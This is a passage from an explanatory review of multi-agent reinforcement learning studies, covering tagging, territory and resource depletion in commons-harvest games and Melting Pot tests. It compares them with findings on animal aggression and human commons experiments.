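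It is much less certain how often fighting rescues the supply. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten independent Q-learners with a time-out beam in a reconstruction of the game, as a baseline for a study of reputation. Averaged over ten runs, the harvest per agent peaked near 67 and then declined to roughly 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, about what one would expect if the apples ran out halfway through a 1,000-step episode. Wu reports no recovery, although training continued past 5,000 episodes and the original agents began to recover at around episode 1,500.

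Several differences might explain this. Wu's agents saw only five squares around them, whereas the original agents saw twenty squares ahead, so Wu's agents had fewer chances to spot a rival and hit it. Wu also used ten agents instead of twelve, on a different map. We can't tell which difference was decisive, if any.

The self-interested agents in Guo and colleagues' study also failed to conserve apples. In a version with two closed rooms, where agents could defend the entrances with a beam, they left fewer than two apples on the map on average. Agents trained on the group's pooled reward earned nearly five times as much there, and about six times as much on an open map. A hit in this version sends its target back to a starting place, which may reduce the number of active harvesters much less than a 25-step removal does. That would fit Perolat and colleagues' explanation, but Guo and colleagues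 also used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The original paper, by Perolat and colleagues, also has reporting problems. A reviewer asked how many runs went into the training curves, and the published caption still doesn't give a number. The beam is 10 squares long in the caption but 20 in the appendix. Neither problem casts much doubt on the recovery itself, but both make it harder to work out why a reconstruction behaves differently. We can reasonably conclude that conflict *can* sustain a shared resource among learners like these, but there isn't yet good evidence that it usually does.

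### One armed agent and its territory

Frequent tagging can reduce crowding even if no agent defends a particular area. To test whether an agent would learn to keep others out of an area, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire the tagging beam.

The armed agent learned to control a territory, which let it collect more apples than the others while staying in a smaller part of the map. This happened across repeated runs with different random seeds. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner, where the apples stayed healthy while the eleven other agents stripped most of the remaining map.

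We would expect this from the arithmetic of the five-square patch. Once an agent can be confident that nobody else will eat the last apple, leaving it there becomes the better choice. Economists similarly argue that a private owner who alone receives the future yield of a property has a reason to protect it. Perolat and colleagues had already found that a learner alone on a map harvests sustainably, and the armed agent made part of a crowded map resemble that situation. It received no reward for owning land or keeping others out, but learned to do both because they led to more apples.

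The measurements don't fully establish that the armed agent defended a territory. Perolat and colleagues measured an agent's range by how much its position varied. A small range could be a result of success, since an agent in a rich patch has no reason to leave and agents on bare ground have to keep moving. The armed agent was also the only one that no other agent could remove, which would have increased its harvest even if it had defended nothing. The recorded episodes are therefore important evidence, because they show the armed agent using its beam to keep others out of an area.

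Holding territory is closer to the ordinary meaning of power than tagging a rival is. A tagged rival returns after 25 steps, but an agent that controls a patch controls everything that will grow there for the rest of the episode. Still, the patch grows only apples, and the agent is rewarded only for apples. The run is evidence that an agent with a large enough advantage in force will learn to use it to exclude others. It doesn't show whether agents would try to acquire such an advantage, because the experimenters created the imbalance themselves.

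### Walls and inequality

Perolat and colleagues then returned the beam to all twelve agents and built four new maps divided into regions. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples. The first of these had walls around each region with a single entrance, the second had two more entrances per region, and the third had no interior walls. The fourth map had single entrances again, but the apples in its top left region were closer together, so they grew back faster.

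Inequality was greater where agents could more easily exclude others. An agent can defend a single doorway by pointing a beam at it, but rivals can enter another way if the region has three entrances or no walls. All twelve agents had the same abilities and learning rule, so their incomes differed because of what each happened to learn and when.

To find out whether an early lead lasted, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed its later rewards. The result depended on the map:

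| Map | What happened to the early leader |
|---|---|
| Single entrances, equal regions | Gained a large lead, then lost it |
| Single entrances, one richer region | Kept its lead; the others never caught up |
| Extra entrances | Gained no special advantage |
| No interior walls | Gained no special advantage |

The two maps with single entrances probably differ because latecomers have different options on each. If all regions are equally good, an agent that learns late to guard a doorway can take another region and earn as much as the leader. If one region is much richer, there is only one best doorway to guard, and the agent already guarding it has had the most practice. Perolat and colleagues don't test this explanation. The histories also follow only one leader on each map, so they are weak evidence that early advantages generally last. The link between walls and inequality is better supported,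 because it appears in the distribution of equality scores over many runs.

Walls let one agent monopolise a region in the 2017 experiments, but they can also protect a resource that nobody is guarding. When Guo and colleagues added a single self-interested agent to a group trained on pooled reward, it did severe damage on their open map by stripping one patch after another. On their map with two closed rooms, it took more than one such agent to do comparable damage. After stripping one room, a lone agent has to find the entrance to the other, and that delay gives the remaining apples some protection.

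### Would any agent gain by putting down its beam?

If five or six agents with beams can keep the harvest at a good level, the others could in principle leave their beams unused and save the time. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to find out whether an agent would benefit from doing so. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which is about either-or choices whose results depend on how many other people choose the same thing. Schelling begins with ice hockey players who go without helmets, partly because many of them believe a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

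In the commons game, the choice is between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. The diagram plots the average returns of taggers, non-taggers and the whole group against the number of non-taggers. Like the payoff matrices for Gathering, it covers only the policies tested.

The diagram drawn after 3,000 episodes of training can be read in three steps.

1. Compare taggers with non-taggers at each point along the axis. The taggers always earn more. Whatever the others do, then, an agent is better off tagging.
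2. Since this is true for every agent, all twelve will tag. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.
3. Look for the highest point of the group average. Perolat and colleagues place it at seven non-taggers, which leaves five taggers. The group therefore earns less at its equilibrium than it could.

One reviewer thought the peak was at six non-taggers instead of seven. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but it indicates that the curve is fairly flat at the top and that the exact number shouldn't be relied on much.

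The structure resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that a group with no taggers also does worse than a mixed one. Some agents have to tag to keep the number of harvesters down, but beyond a certain point more tagging presumably just wastes time. The best arrangement is also unfair, because the seven agents that don't tag would earn less than the five that do. Any of the seven could earn more by starting to tag, so the arrangement seems unlikely to last without some way to compensate them.

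Perolat and colleagues drew the same diagram after only 500 episodes, when replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone else's returns. By 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, replacing another tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. They don't spell out the cause, but territory would explain it. A tagger that gives up its beam stops competing for the good patches and adds to the crowd outside them. By learning, the agents had changed their own incentives and split into two groups with opposed interests.

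### What the agents could not do

People who share a fishery or an irrigation system often avoid its collapse, largely by talking. Perolat and colleagues note that people bargain, try to build consensus, think about what others are thinking, and take disputes to local officials, none of which their agents could do. The agents also could not make or enforce promises, so seven of them could not agree to stop tagging in return for a share of the extra apples that the Schelling diagram suggests would have been available.

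The beam replaced an option from experiments with human participants, who could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues consider the beam more realistic because it affects what happens in the game as well as the scores. The reviewer who questioned the peak of the diagram was not persuaded by this either, suggesting that the beam and the fine create different incentives, and also wanted to see how learning would change if tagging carried an explicit penalty. The criticism seems right, because the recovery of the commons depends on time-outs reducing the pressure on the apples no matter whom the beam hits. A fine would lower the target's score but leave it free to go on harvesting.

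In the published version of their paper, Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error alone, without advanced cognitive abilities, may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource effectively. However, after thousands of episodes, their agents collected only slightly more than when they moved at random, and they did so by keeping some agents out of play. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who rebuilt the game for their own experiments, object that the study offers no satisfactory solution to the safety problems it raises, because the rewards rise through tagging. This doesn't refute the results, since Perolat and colleagues were trying to describe what such learners do, but it is a good reason not to treat a recovered harvest as a sign that the agents have learned to cooperate. Efficiency measures only the apples collected, not the effect on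 tagged agents, which are removed for 25 steps. A designer who counted removal as a real harm could judge the same run a failure.

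## When does attacking a rival pay?

Agents in Gathering attacked more when apples were scarce, and agents in the commons-harvest game learned to use the beam against rivals once they had nearly run out of food. Even when food is scarce, an attack is worthwhile only if it removes the rival for long enough to make up for the time spent aiming, and if the attacker can collect what the rival would have eaten.

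### A small model of tagging

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two agents share a supply of S apples per step, and each can gather at most h apples per step. While both are in play they split the supply evenly, so each gets S/2, or h if S/2 is more than it can gather. An agent that wants to tag its rival spends k steps finding it and aiming, and gathers nothing in that time. It then has the apples to itself for N steps. In apples, the gain and the cost are

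gain = N × [min(h, S) − min(h, S/2)],

cost = k × min(h, S/2).

With h = 0.5, N = 25 and k = 10, three levels of supply give these results:

| Supply per step (S) | Harvest per step with a rival | Harvest per step alone | Gain from tagging | Cost of aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

At a supply of 1.2, each agent already gathers as fast as it can, so it gains nothing by removing its rival. At 0.8, apples are still scarce because the two agents could gather more than there are. But the attacker can't pick up everything its rival leaves behind, and the extra 0.1 apples per step don't make up for the time spent aiming. Tagging breaks even at a supply of about 0.71, where 25 × (0.5 − S/2) = 10 × S/2. Between 0.71 and 1, the agents compete for apples but have no reason to attack each other.

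The break-even supply depends on how long tagging removes a rival. If a removal lasts 100 steps instead of 25, tagging is worthwhile up to a supply of about 0.91. If it lasts 10 steps or fewer, tagging is never worthwhile, however scarce the apples are, because the attacker loses at least as much while aiming as it gains afterwards. This fits the parameter sweep in Gathering, where agents fired more when removals were longer.

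Discounting also matters, because the loss from attacking comes before the gain. At a supply of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is worth about 4.0 apples when the agent starts to aim, and the loss about 1.9. At a discount factor of 0.9, the gain shrinks to about 0.65 apples and the loss only to 1.3, so an agent that discounts this heavily should keep picking apples. Leibo and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they varied the discount factor.

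With more rivals, most of the benefit of an attack goes to bystanders. Suppose twelve agents share a supply of 2.4 and each gets 0.2 per step, as in the first row of the table. If one agent tags another, the remaining eleven get about 0.218 each. The attacker gains roughly 0.45 apples over 25 steps but gives up 2 while aiming. It would gain overall only if aiming took about two steps or less, or if it could also keep the bystanders away. Both were easier in the commons-harvest game, where the beam was wide and needed only one hit, and where one agent could guard a doorway on the walled maps. The model also leaves out regrowth, which gives an agent in that game a further reason to remove its rivals.

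So far, an attacker has lost only the apples it could have gathered while attacking, and this loss shrinks with the supply. At a supply of 0.04, tagging gains 0.5 apples and loses 0.2, so it is still worthwhile. If each attack also carries a fixed loss of 1.5 apples, such as from an injury or a penalty for firing, then tagging at a supply of 0.1 gains 1.25 apples and loses 2. With this fixed loss, tagging is worthwhile only at supplies between 0.2 and about 0.63. Gathering has no fixed loss, so the model gives no lower limit on the supply at which gathering is worthwhile, although an agent learning from noisy experience might fail to notice a gain of a fraction of an apple.

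### Economic defendability

Biologists have long studied the same trade-off in animals. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, Brown (1964) asked why some birds defend large feeding areas while others defend only a nest. He argued that what a species defends depends on two conditions. Individuals must compete for the resource because there is less of it than they would ideally have. It must also be economically defendable, meaning that the gain from defending it outweighs the time and energy spent, the opportunities missed and the risk of injury.

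For Brandt's cormorant, food meets the first condition but not the second. The bird nests on cliffs and islands along the Pacific coast and feeds at sea, where it couldn't defend a fishing ground. Brown argued that competition for fish, however intense, can't lead to feeding territories. The cormorants do defend the nest and a few feet around it, where space is limited and a bird can guard it.

Sage grouse don't compete for food in the breeding season because it is plentiful. A male could physically defend a patch of food for its young, but the effort would be wasted. The males fight over mates instead, on communal display grounds where dominant males obtained 74 per cent of 174 observed matings. Low aggression over one resource therefore doesn't imply that an animal is peaceful in general.

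When animals can't monopolise a resource, they may still compete for it by eating faster. *Cofeeding at rich clumped food patches in free-ranging dogs* (2025) describes this "scramble" competition, in which fighting only takes time away from feeding. The collapse in the commons-harvest game looks much like a scramble, since it happened when the agents had stopped using the beam.

One part of Brown's theory doesn't carry over to these games. He suggested that aggression could persist in a species even where it brings the aggressor little extra food, if it stops less aggressive birds from breeding. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves compared with others, so a rival's loss can count as a gain. An agent in Gathering receives reward only for its own apples, so if it already gathers as fast as it can, a rival's failure doesn't increase its reward.

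### Does aggression peak at middling abundance?

If the losses from fighting are fixed, animals should fight little when food is very scarce, more at intermediate amounts, and little again when it is plentiful. *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* (2015) describes a lower and an upper threshold of resource density, with defence worthwhile only between them. Because individuals differ, fighting in a group may rise and fall gradually instead of changing sharply at two thresholds.

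The best evidence comes from laboratory fish. In *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids*, Grant, Girard and colleagues (2002) varied the food supply 24-fold in one experiment and 64-fold in another. In both experiments, aggression was low when food was scarce, rose as food increased, and fell when there was more than enough. The fish met more often at intermediate amounts of food, which explains part of the peak, but a larger share of those meetings also led to aggression.

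Toobaie and Grant (2013), in *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*, found the same pattern in young rainbow trout. They put twelve fish at a time in an artificial stream for a week and tested six daily rations, from about 0.6 to 20 per cent of the fish's body weight, with five groups on each. At a ration of 5 per cent, the fish made about 130 attacks in 15 minutes of observation. They made about 45 at the smallest ration and at the two largest, where they left some food uneaten. Territorial defence never disappeared entirely, although a strict version of the threshold theory would require it to.

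The 5 per cent ration is also about the most that such fish usually find in the wild. Toobaie and Grant infer that trout in natural streams should generally become more aggressive as food increases, except during brief gluts. The opposite happened in Gathering. The trout results don't fit a simple rule that scarcity causes aggression, although Toobaie and Grant could not rule out that the fish simply had more intruders to chase when there was more food.

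Male fruit flies apparently fight less on very large food patches because there is plenty to eat, not because a large area is too hard to guard. In *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila* (2014), Lim, Eyjólfsdóttir and colleagues placed pairs of males on food patches of different sizes. The flies lunged at each other more as the patch grew to 707 square millimetres, and less as it grew from there to 2,376. When the researchers diluted the food in the largest patch to 30 per cent, giving it about as many calories as the 707-square-millimetre patch, fighting returned to the level seen on that smaller patch. The flies also fought more in an arena covered evenly with food than in one without food, although they spent no more time close together.

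Edmunds, Wigby and Perry (2021), in *‘Hangry’ Drosophila*, found that male flies fought more after going without food for over a day, even though they had lost weight. A small amount of food may be worth more to a starving animal, so scarcity can make food more valuable even as it leaves less to win. Agents in Gathering don't get hungry, and each apple is worth one point to them however many they have eaten.

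Field results are less clear. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, recorded every visit by tagged birds to 45 feeders spread over 44 hectares. Neither sweeter nectar nor more competitors changed how effectively a bird seemed to keep competitors away, but each bird had its feeder less to itself when the nectar was sweeter or competitors were more numerous. The study tested only two strengths of nectar, too few to trace a peak, and counted visits, not attacks. *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* (2023) found that the patchiness of food partly explained contests between clans of Asian elephants but not those within clans.

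Toobaie and Grant note that many studies show aggression falling as food becomes abundant, fewer show it rising at first, and very few show both. A peak at moderate abundance is therefore well supported in a few species under laboratory conditions but uncertain elsewhere. In Gathering, aggression also falls as apples become abundant. An experimenter could look for the initial rise by subtracting a fraction of a point for each shot and making apples extremely rare.

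### When the rival fights back

The tagging model treats the rival as a passive target. The hawk-dove game, which grew out of 1973 work by John Maynard Smith and George Price, includes the rival's response. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two doves share the resource, so each gets V/2 on average. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or losing C to injury, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

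Let V be 4 and C be 10. A hawk then gets 4 against a dove and −3 against another hawk, while a dove gets 2 against a dove and 0 against a hawk. Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when nearly everyone is a hawk. The two do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C, here 40 per cent. A hawk's average payoff is then 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove's is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the resource becomes twice as valuable, that share rises to 80 per cent. Animals also seem to fight harder over more valuable food. *Colony-level aggression escalates with the value of food resources* (Han, Phillips and Elgar, 2023) reports this in contests between ant colonies.

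When V is at least as large as C, playing hawk is the better choice whatever the others do. The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma if V is larger than C, and as in Chicken if C is larger. This helps explain why Gathering produced so many Prisoner's Dilemmas, since a tagged agent loses only the apples it would otherwise have collected. If each hit also took away many points, mutual fighting could become the worst outcome for both agents, and one of them would do better to give way.

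### From fighting to deference

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied how learners play Chicken, a game in which fighting hurts both players. In each episode, they divided six agents into random pairs, and each pair played one round. Each agent saw only an index number identifying its opponent, then chose hawk or dove. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove got −2.

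Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, each with six separate neural networks. They counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk at least 55 percentage points more often than the other when the two met. In the populations they examined closely, every pair developed a dominance relationship in which one agent nearly always played hawk and the other nearly always played dove.

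Chance largely determined which agents dominated which. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible hierarchies, and the 300 populations settled into 248 different ones. Of these, only 17 contained a cycle in which, for example, A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A. In the others, the agents could be ranked from top to bottom.

An agent at the bottom of the hierarchy gets −2 in every encounter, but resisting would bring −10 as long as the others keep playing hawk. Each dominant agent thus enforces the hierarchy just by maximising its own reward. The agents also need to recognise one another. When Rachum and colleagues replaced a growing share of the index numbers with random ones, the differences between dominant and subordinate agents shrank.

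A hierarchy could outlast some of its members. The researchers placed two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones. The relationships that the four newcomers developed among themselves matched those of the original agents whose positions they took in a median of about 80 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Perhaps a newcomer that the trained agents always yield to learns to play hawk against everyone before it learns to tell its opponents apart.

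Measured aggression persisted in these groups. In a settled hierarchy, one agent in every pair plays hawk, so the average rate of hawk play is about a half, but clashes between two hawks disappear. A count of attacks alone, like the count of beam shots in Gathering, would not distinguish a stable hierarchy from a group whose agents played hawk at random half the time and often had damaging clashes.

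The payoffs favour this result more than those of an ordinary social dilemma would. A dominant and a subordinate agent together get 5 − 2 = 3, while two peaceful agents get 0. Deference is therefore better for the pair than mutual restraint, whereas in an ordinary social dilemma mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The game also has no map, no aiming and no food supply to exhaust. Rachum and colleagues compared the agents' hierarchies with those of hens and mice, but for the mice they chose the learning rate that gave the closest match, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. The experiment shows that simple learners can replace harmful fights with stable deference, but not whether agents in Gathering would do so if being hit carried a large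 penalty.

### People sharing a commons

People in laboratory versions of the commons also tend to exhaust the resource at first. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), participants harvested a renewable resource on a shared screen in real time. Without communication, they depleted it quickly in round after round. When they could talk face to face, they agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly.

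Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, ran a similar experiment with 115 students in 23 groups of five. Each group shared a grid of 29 by 29 squares that started with 210 tokens, worth two cents each. An empty square could produce a new token only if a neighbouring square held one, much as in the commons-harvest game. Each group harvested for six four-minute periods, and players could exchange text messages before three of them. They typically divided the grid into five parts, the four corners and the middle. They also agreed to spare isolated tokens so that more could grow, and most groups planned to take all the remaining tokens in the last 30 seconds.

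The players created these territories by agreement, whereas the armed agent in the commons-harvest game held its corner with a beam. The players had no way to remove one another, so the experiment shows that a group can divide a resource without such a weapon, but not whether people who had one would use it.

Talking increased the harvest considerably. In Janssen's statistical model, a group without communication started from about 300 tokens per period. Being able to chat added about 60, and each period of chat added about 52 more if players could see the whole field, but only about 20 if they could see just six squares around them. Players who were out of sight were more likely to take tokens that had few other tokens nearby, which slows regrowth. Promises were less effective when others could not check them. Groups that had talked earlier still harvested about 98 tokens more per period.

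*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release from Arizona State University, reports experiments with more than 400 students in which communication increased the harvest but the ability to impose costly fines did not. Janssen notes that earlier experiments, with simpler resources, had found that such fines increase cooperation, so their effect seems to depend on the setting. According to the press release, agreements broke down only when one or two members of a group ignored the rules.

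Private plots had some of the same effects on people as territories had on the agents. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let groups of five pay to divide an open field into individual plots, which the computer enforced imperfectly. About half the participants were willing to pay. When the field reopened to everyone in the next round, groups that had experienced private plots behaved differently from those that had only known open access. Earnings rose, but so did inequality, as it had among the agents on the walled maps.

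## Do the results hold in other environments and against unfamiliar agents?

In the Gathering and commons-harvest experiments, agents mostly played against the same rivals they had trained with, so we can't tell how they would act toward unfamiliar agents. An agent that rarely fires may look peaceful only because its usual rivals have learned to keep away.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of games for testing agents alongside others they didn't encounter in training. It gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars need to drive well in both cases, and among unfamiliar vehicles.

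### Training on a game, then meeting strangers

Researchers using Melting Pot can train their agents on a game however they like, but not with the unfamiliar agents used in the tests. After training, the researchers' agents (the focal population) stop learning and play the same game with the unfamiliar agents (the background population). The main score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

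The focal agents are the majority in some tests ("resident" mode) and the minority ("visitor" mode) or half of the group in others. Another test fills every place with copies of a single trained agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The first release had 21 games and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 tests.

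A group that does well together can still fail these tests. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group averaged 238 points per agent with its training partners but only 1.5 when copies of one member filled every place. Each member had done part of the work and relied on the others for the rest. Fighting skills can also transfer poorly, as the laser-tag experiment with mismatched partners showed. A group whose members never attack one another also has no reason to learn self-defence.

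The strangers are reinforcement learners too. To make some of them aggressive, Agapiou and colleagues gave certain agents an extra reward for tagging, trained others alongside them on the game's ordinary rewards, and used the second group as strangers. These agents had become quick to tag although nothing rewarded them for it directly, apparently because they had trained among attackers. Agapiou and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't give tagging rates.

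### Open ground, one door or two

Melting Pot has three versions of the commons-harvest game, each with sixteen players in the 2021 release. In *Commons Harvest: Open*, apples grow on open ground. In *Closed*, they grow in rooms that one agent can defend by tagging whoever comes down the corridor. In *Partnership*, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents. Apples grow back at between a tenth and a half of the rates in the original game, depending on how many other apples are nearby.

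Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE). Unlike the agents in Gathering, these had short-term memory. The researchers trained each kind once on individual reward and once on group reward, where every agent receives the average of what all agents collect. Each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes. The table gives the range of average returns per agent across the three algorithms when agents played with their training partners.

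| Version | Individual reward | Group reward | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 50.6–99.4 | 16.8–27.6 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19.0–21.1 | 20.1–45.3 | 0.2 |

On open ground, the self-interested agents collected about half as many apples as agents that chose their actions at random. Random agents eat slowly, so more patches survive to produce new apples. The three algorithms differ considerably, yet their scores were almost identical, which suggests that each group quickly ate nearly everything it started with and got little afterwards.

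The original commons study found the same kind of collapse, but the harvest recovered once agents learned to tag one another often. In Melting Pot, the self-interested agents also had a beam for tagging, but they still did far worse than random play after about a million episodes. Slower regrowth, a larger group and a shorter view (9 squares ahead instead of 20) may have made recovery harder.

In *Closed*, the self-interested agents did much better than those trained on group reward. Comparing the two rewards on the same map is more informative than comparing scores between *Closed* and *Open*, which would be misleading because the maps differ and random players hardly ever reach the apples in the rooms. Like the armed agent in the original commons study, an agent guarding a room can safely leave apples to regrow.

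A likely reason for the group-reward agents' low scores in *Closed* is that group reward makes it hard to learn which actions help. An agent that finds a room and eats an apple receives only a sixteenth of a point for it, mixed in with rewards for whatever the other fifteen are doing. Leibo and colleagues mention this difficulty as a general reason why group-reward agents did worse across the suite, though they don't test whether it explains the result in *Closed*. The low scores don't mean that group reward discouraged agents from shutting others out, since exclusion can increase the group's total too if guards harvest carefully.

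In SocialJax's closed-room game, by contrast, agents trained on pooled reward did much better than self-interested ones, so a defensible door doesn't guarantee that self-interested agents will conserve what is behind it. The two studies differ in their maps, their learning algorithms and what a hit does. The 2021 Melting Pot results also come from only one training run per algorithm and type of reward on each game. It is reassuring that three algorithms agree, but the difference between scores of 51 and 99 could be partly luck.

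In *Partnership*, self-interested agents have more trouble with joint exclusion. They scored about 20 with their training partners, and agents trained on group reward matched or beat them. Leibo and colleagues had found in preliminary work that agents rarely learn to trust a partner to guard the other door. To create unfamiliar agents that would act as good partners, they had to penalize those agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each agent then treated its half as a separate room.

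Good partners did not help much. When eight of them joined eight self-interested agents, the V-MPO agents' average return rose from 21 to 28, while the other two kinds of agents did slightly worse. The agents could apparently learn to hold a place alone but not to share one, even with a cooperative partner.

### Restraint is fragile, territory less so

The strangers in the main tests of *Open* tag often and overharvest. Those in *Closed* also tag, but they harvest more carefully if they control a room. The next table shows how the two types of trained agent fared as the number of strangers increased, again as ranges across the three algorithms.

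| Players | Open, individual | Open, group | Closed, individual | Closed, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 training partners | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 50.6–99.4 | 16.8–27.6 |
| 14 trained agents, 2 strangers | 16.1–16.2 | 16.4–24.5 | 47.6–96.8 | 13.3–28.6 |
| 10 trained agents, 6 strangers | 15.9–16.7 | 5.5–13.4 | 37.0–91.4 | 8.0–19.2 |
| 4 trained agents, 12 strangers | not tested | not tested | 34.4–81.2 | 1.5–4.7 |
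| 16 copies of one agent | 16.1–16.3 | 43.7–65.9 | 29.0–78.5 | 5.8–17.3 |

On open ground, two strangers among sixteen players reduced the returns of the group-reward agents by about two thirds. With six strangers, these agents did worse than the self-interested ones. They had learned to leave apples unpicked among others who did the same, but they could not protect those apples from strangers. Guo and colleagues similarly found that one self-interested agent could severely harm a cooperative group on open ground. Some of the loss in Melting Pot may come from time spent tagged out of the game. Agapiou and colleagues added a test with "pacifist" strangers, who overharvest but never tag, so researchers can now separate the effect of overharvesting from that of tagging.

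In *Closed*, the self-interested agents kept most of their returns even when strangers outnumbered them three to one, so what they had learned about holding a room also worked against unfamiliar rivals. They did worse among copies of themselves than among their training partners, perhaps because identical agents tend to head for the same rooms.

Learning to hold a room may depend on who else is learning. As a benchmark, Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents in the test itself, alongside twelve strangers. These agents scored 0, while agents that had first trained among equals scored between 34 and 81 in the same test. Perhaps a beginner surrounded by skilled defenders never holds a room long enough to discover its value. If so, the payoffs alone don't determine whether agents learn to exclude others, even when exclusion would increase their reward.

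In the *Closed* and *Partnership* versions of *Commons Harvest* in Melting Pot 2.0, two of the seven players start each episode inside the apple-growing area. Results from these versions are therefore better evidence about keeping a territory than about seizing one.

### What a return leaves out

These scores don't measure how often agents attack. An agent with a return of 99 may have shot dozens of rivals at its door or kept everyone away with a few early shots. Melting Pot's software records each time one player tags another, so researchers could count attacks, but Leibo and colleagues report returns instead.

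A return can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how well an agent fights or harvests. In *Partnership*, self-interested A3C agents averaged 19.5 apples with their training partners, and 71.6 when four of them joined twelve aggressive agents they hadn't trained with. The trained agents' total harvest was nearly the same in both cases, about 310 apples split among sixteen agents and about 290 split among four. The unfamiliar agents may have harvested little because they were shooting each other, or the four trained agents may have shot them, and the score is consistent with either explanation.

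The average also doesn't measure inequality. A group in which a few agents own all the rooms and the rest get little or nothing can score as well as one that shares. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could take turns harvesting the rooms, which would be fairer, but they have never seen agents learn to do this by themselves. The main score wouldn't reward turn-taking.

Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' returns in tests where trained agents were not the majority, and found that strangers earned more on average alongside agents trained on group reward. This is some evidence about harm to others, which an agent's own score can miss because an agent can raise its score at its neighbours' expense. But strangers' returns are not a measure of aggression, since an agent can reduce a neighbour's harvest by shooting it or by eating first.

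### Territory and permanent removal

In Melting Pot's *Territory* games, agents earn reward by owning pieces of wall instead of by eating. An agent claims a piece by painting it in its colour, either by touching it or with a claiming beam that reaches two squares. In the 2021 version, a claimed piece starts to produce reward after 100 steps and then gives its owner an average of 0.01 points per step, so a piece claimed at the start and held throughout a 1,000-step episode yields about 9 points.

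Agents also have a beam for attacking. Two hits permanently destroy a piece of wall, so nobody can claim it. An agent removed by the beam stays out until the end of the episode, and everything it owned becomes unclaimed. This makes removal far more valuable than in Gathering. An agent that removed a rival with 26 pieces at step 200 and immediately claimed them all would earn about 180 points from them by the end. In practice, the attacker would take time to paint them and might lose its own land while away.

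In *Territory: Rooms*, nine agents start in separate rooms whose walls they can claim, so they have an obvious way to divide the territory peacefully. An agent can break through the walls and invade, but doing so leaves its own room unguarded and gives its neighbours a reason to invade in turn. In *Territory: Open*, all nine start close together at some distance from the walls, with no obvious way to divide them.

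Self-interested A3C agents averaged 236 points in *Rooms* with their training partners, which is what each would score by owning about 26 pieces for nearly the whole episode. When copies of a single agent played together, they averaged 230. Leibo and colleagues expected overly aggressive policies to do very poorly in that test, so these agents had probably learned to divide the pieces mostly peacefully, even though removing a neighbour could be very profitable.

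When one of these agents joined eight aggressive strangers, its average return fell to 27. An agent trained directly against the same strangers scored 273, more than the peaceful group had earned per agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy in this test is often to wait for a battle and then take the land of the agents removed in it, but they don't report whether the agent that scored 273 did this. Its score does show that the peaceful agents could have done better. They had learned to live beside agents that stayed in their rooms, which helped them little among aggressive ones.

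The results for self-interested V-MPO agents are harder to explain. They averaged 54 points in *Rooms* with their training partners, but 128 when an aggressive stranger took one of the nine places. Fighting among themselves or inefficient painting could explain the low score with training partners, but neither obviously explains why an aggressive stranger would help. Finding out would require counts of removals and destroyed walls.

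Melting Pot 2.0 includes a promising test of whether agents attack without a reason. In some versions of *Territory*, one or more of the other players never move, claim anything or defend themselves. Shooting such a player gains nothing, but an agent can't know that the player will never compete, so an early shot may be a precaution. If agents kept shooting motionless players late in the episode, when there is less left to gain, that would suggest a habit learned against active rivals. Agapiou and colleagues designed the test to see whether agents take advantage of the available land, and they score it by return.

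### Evidence from other research groups

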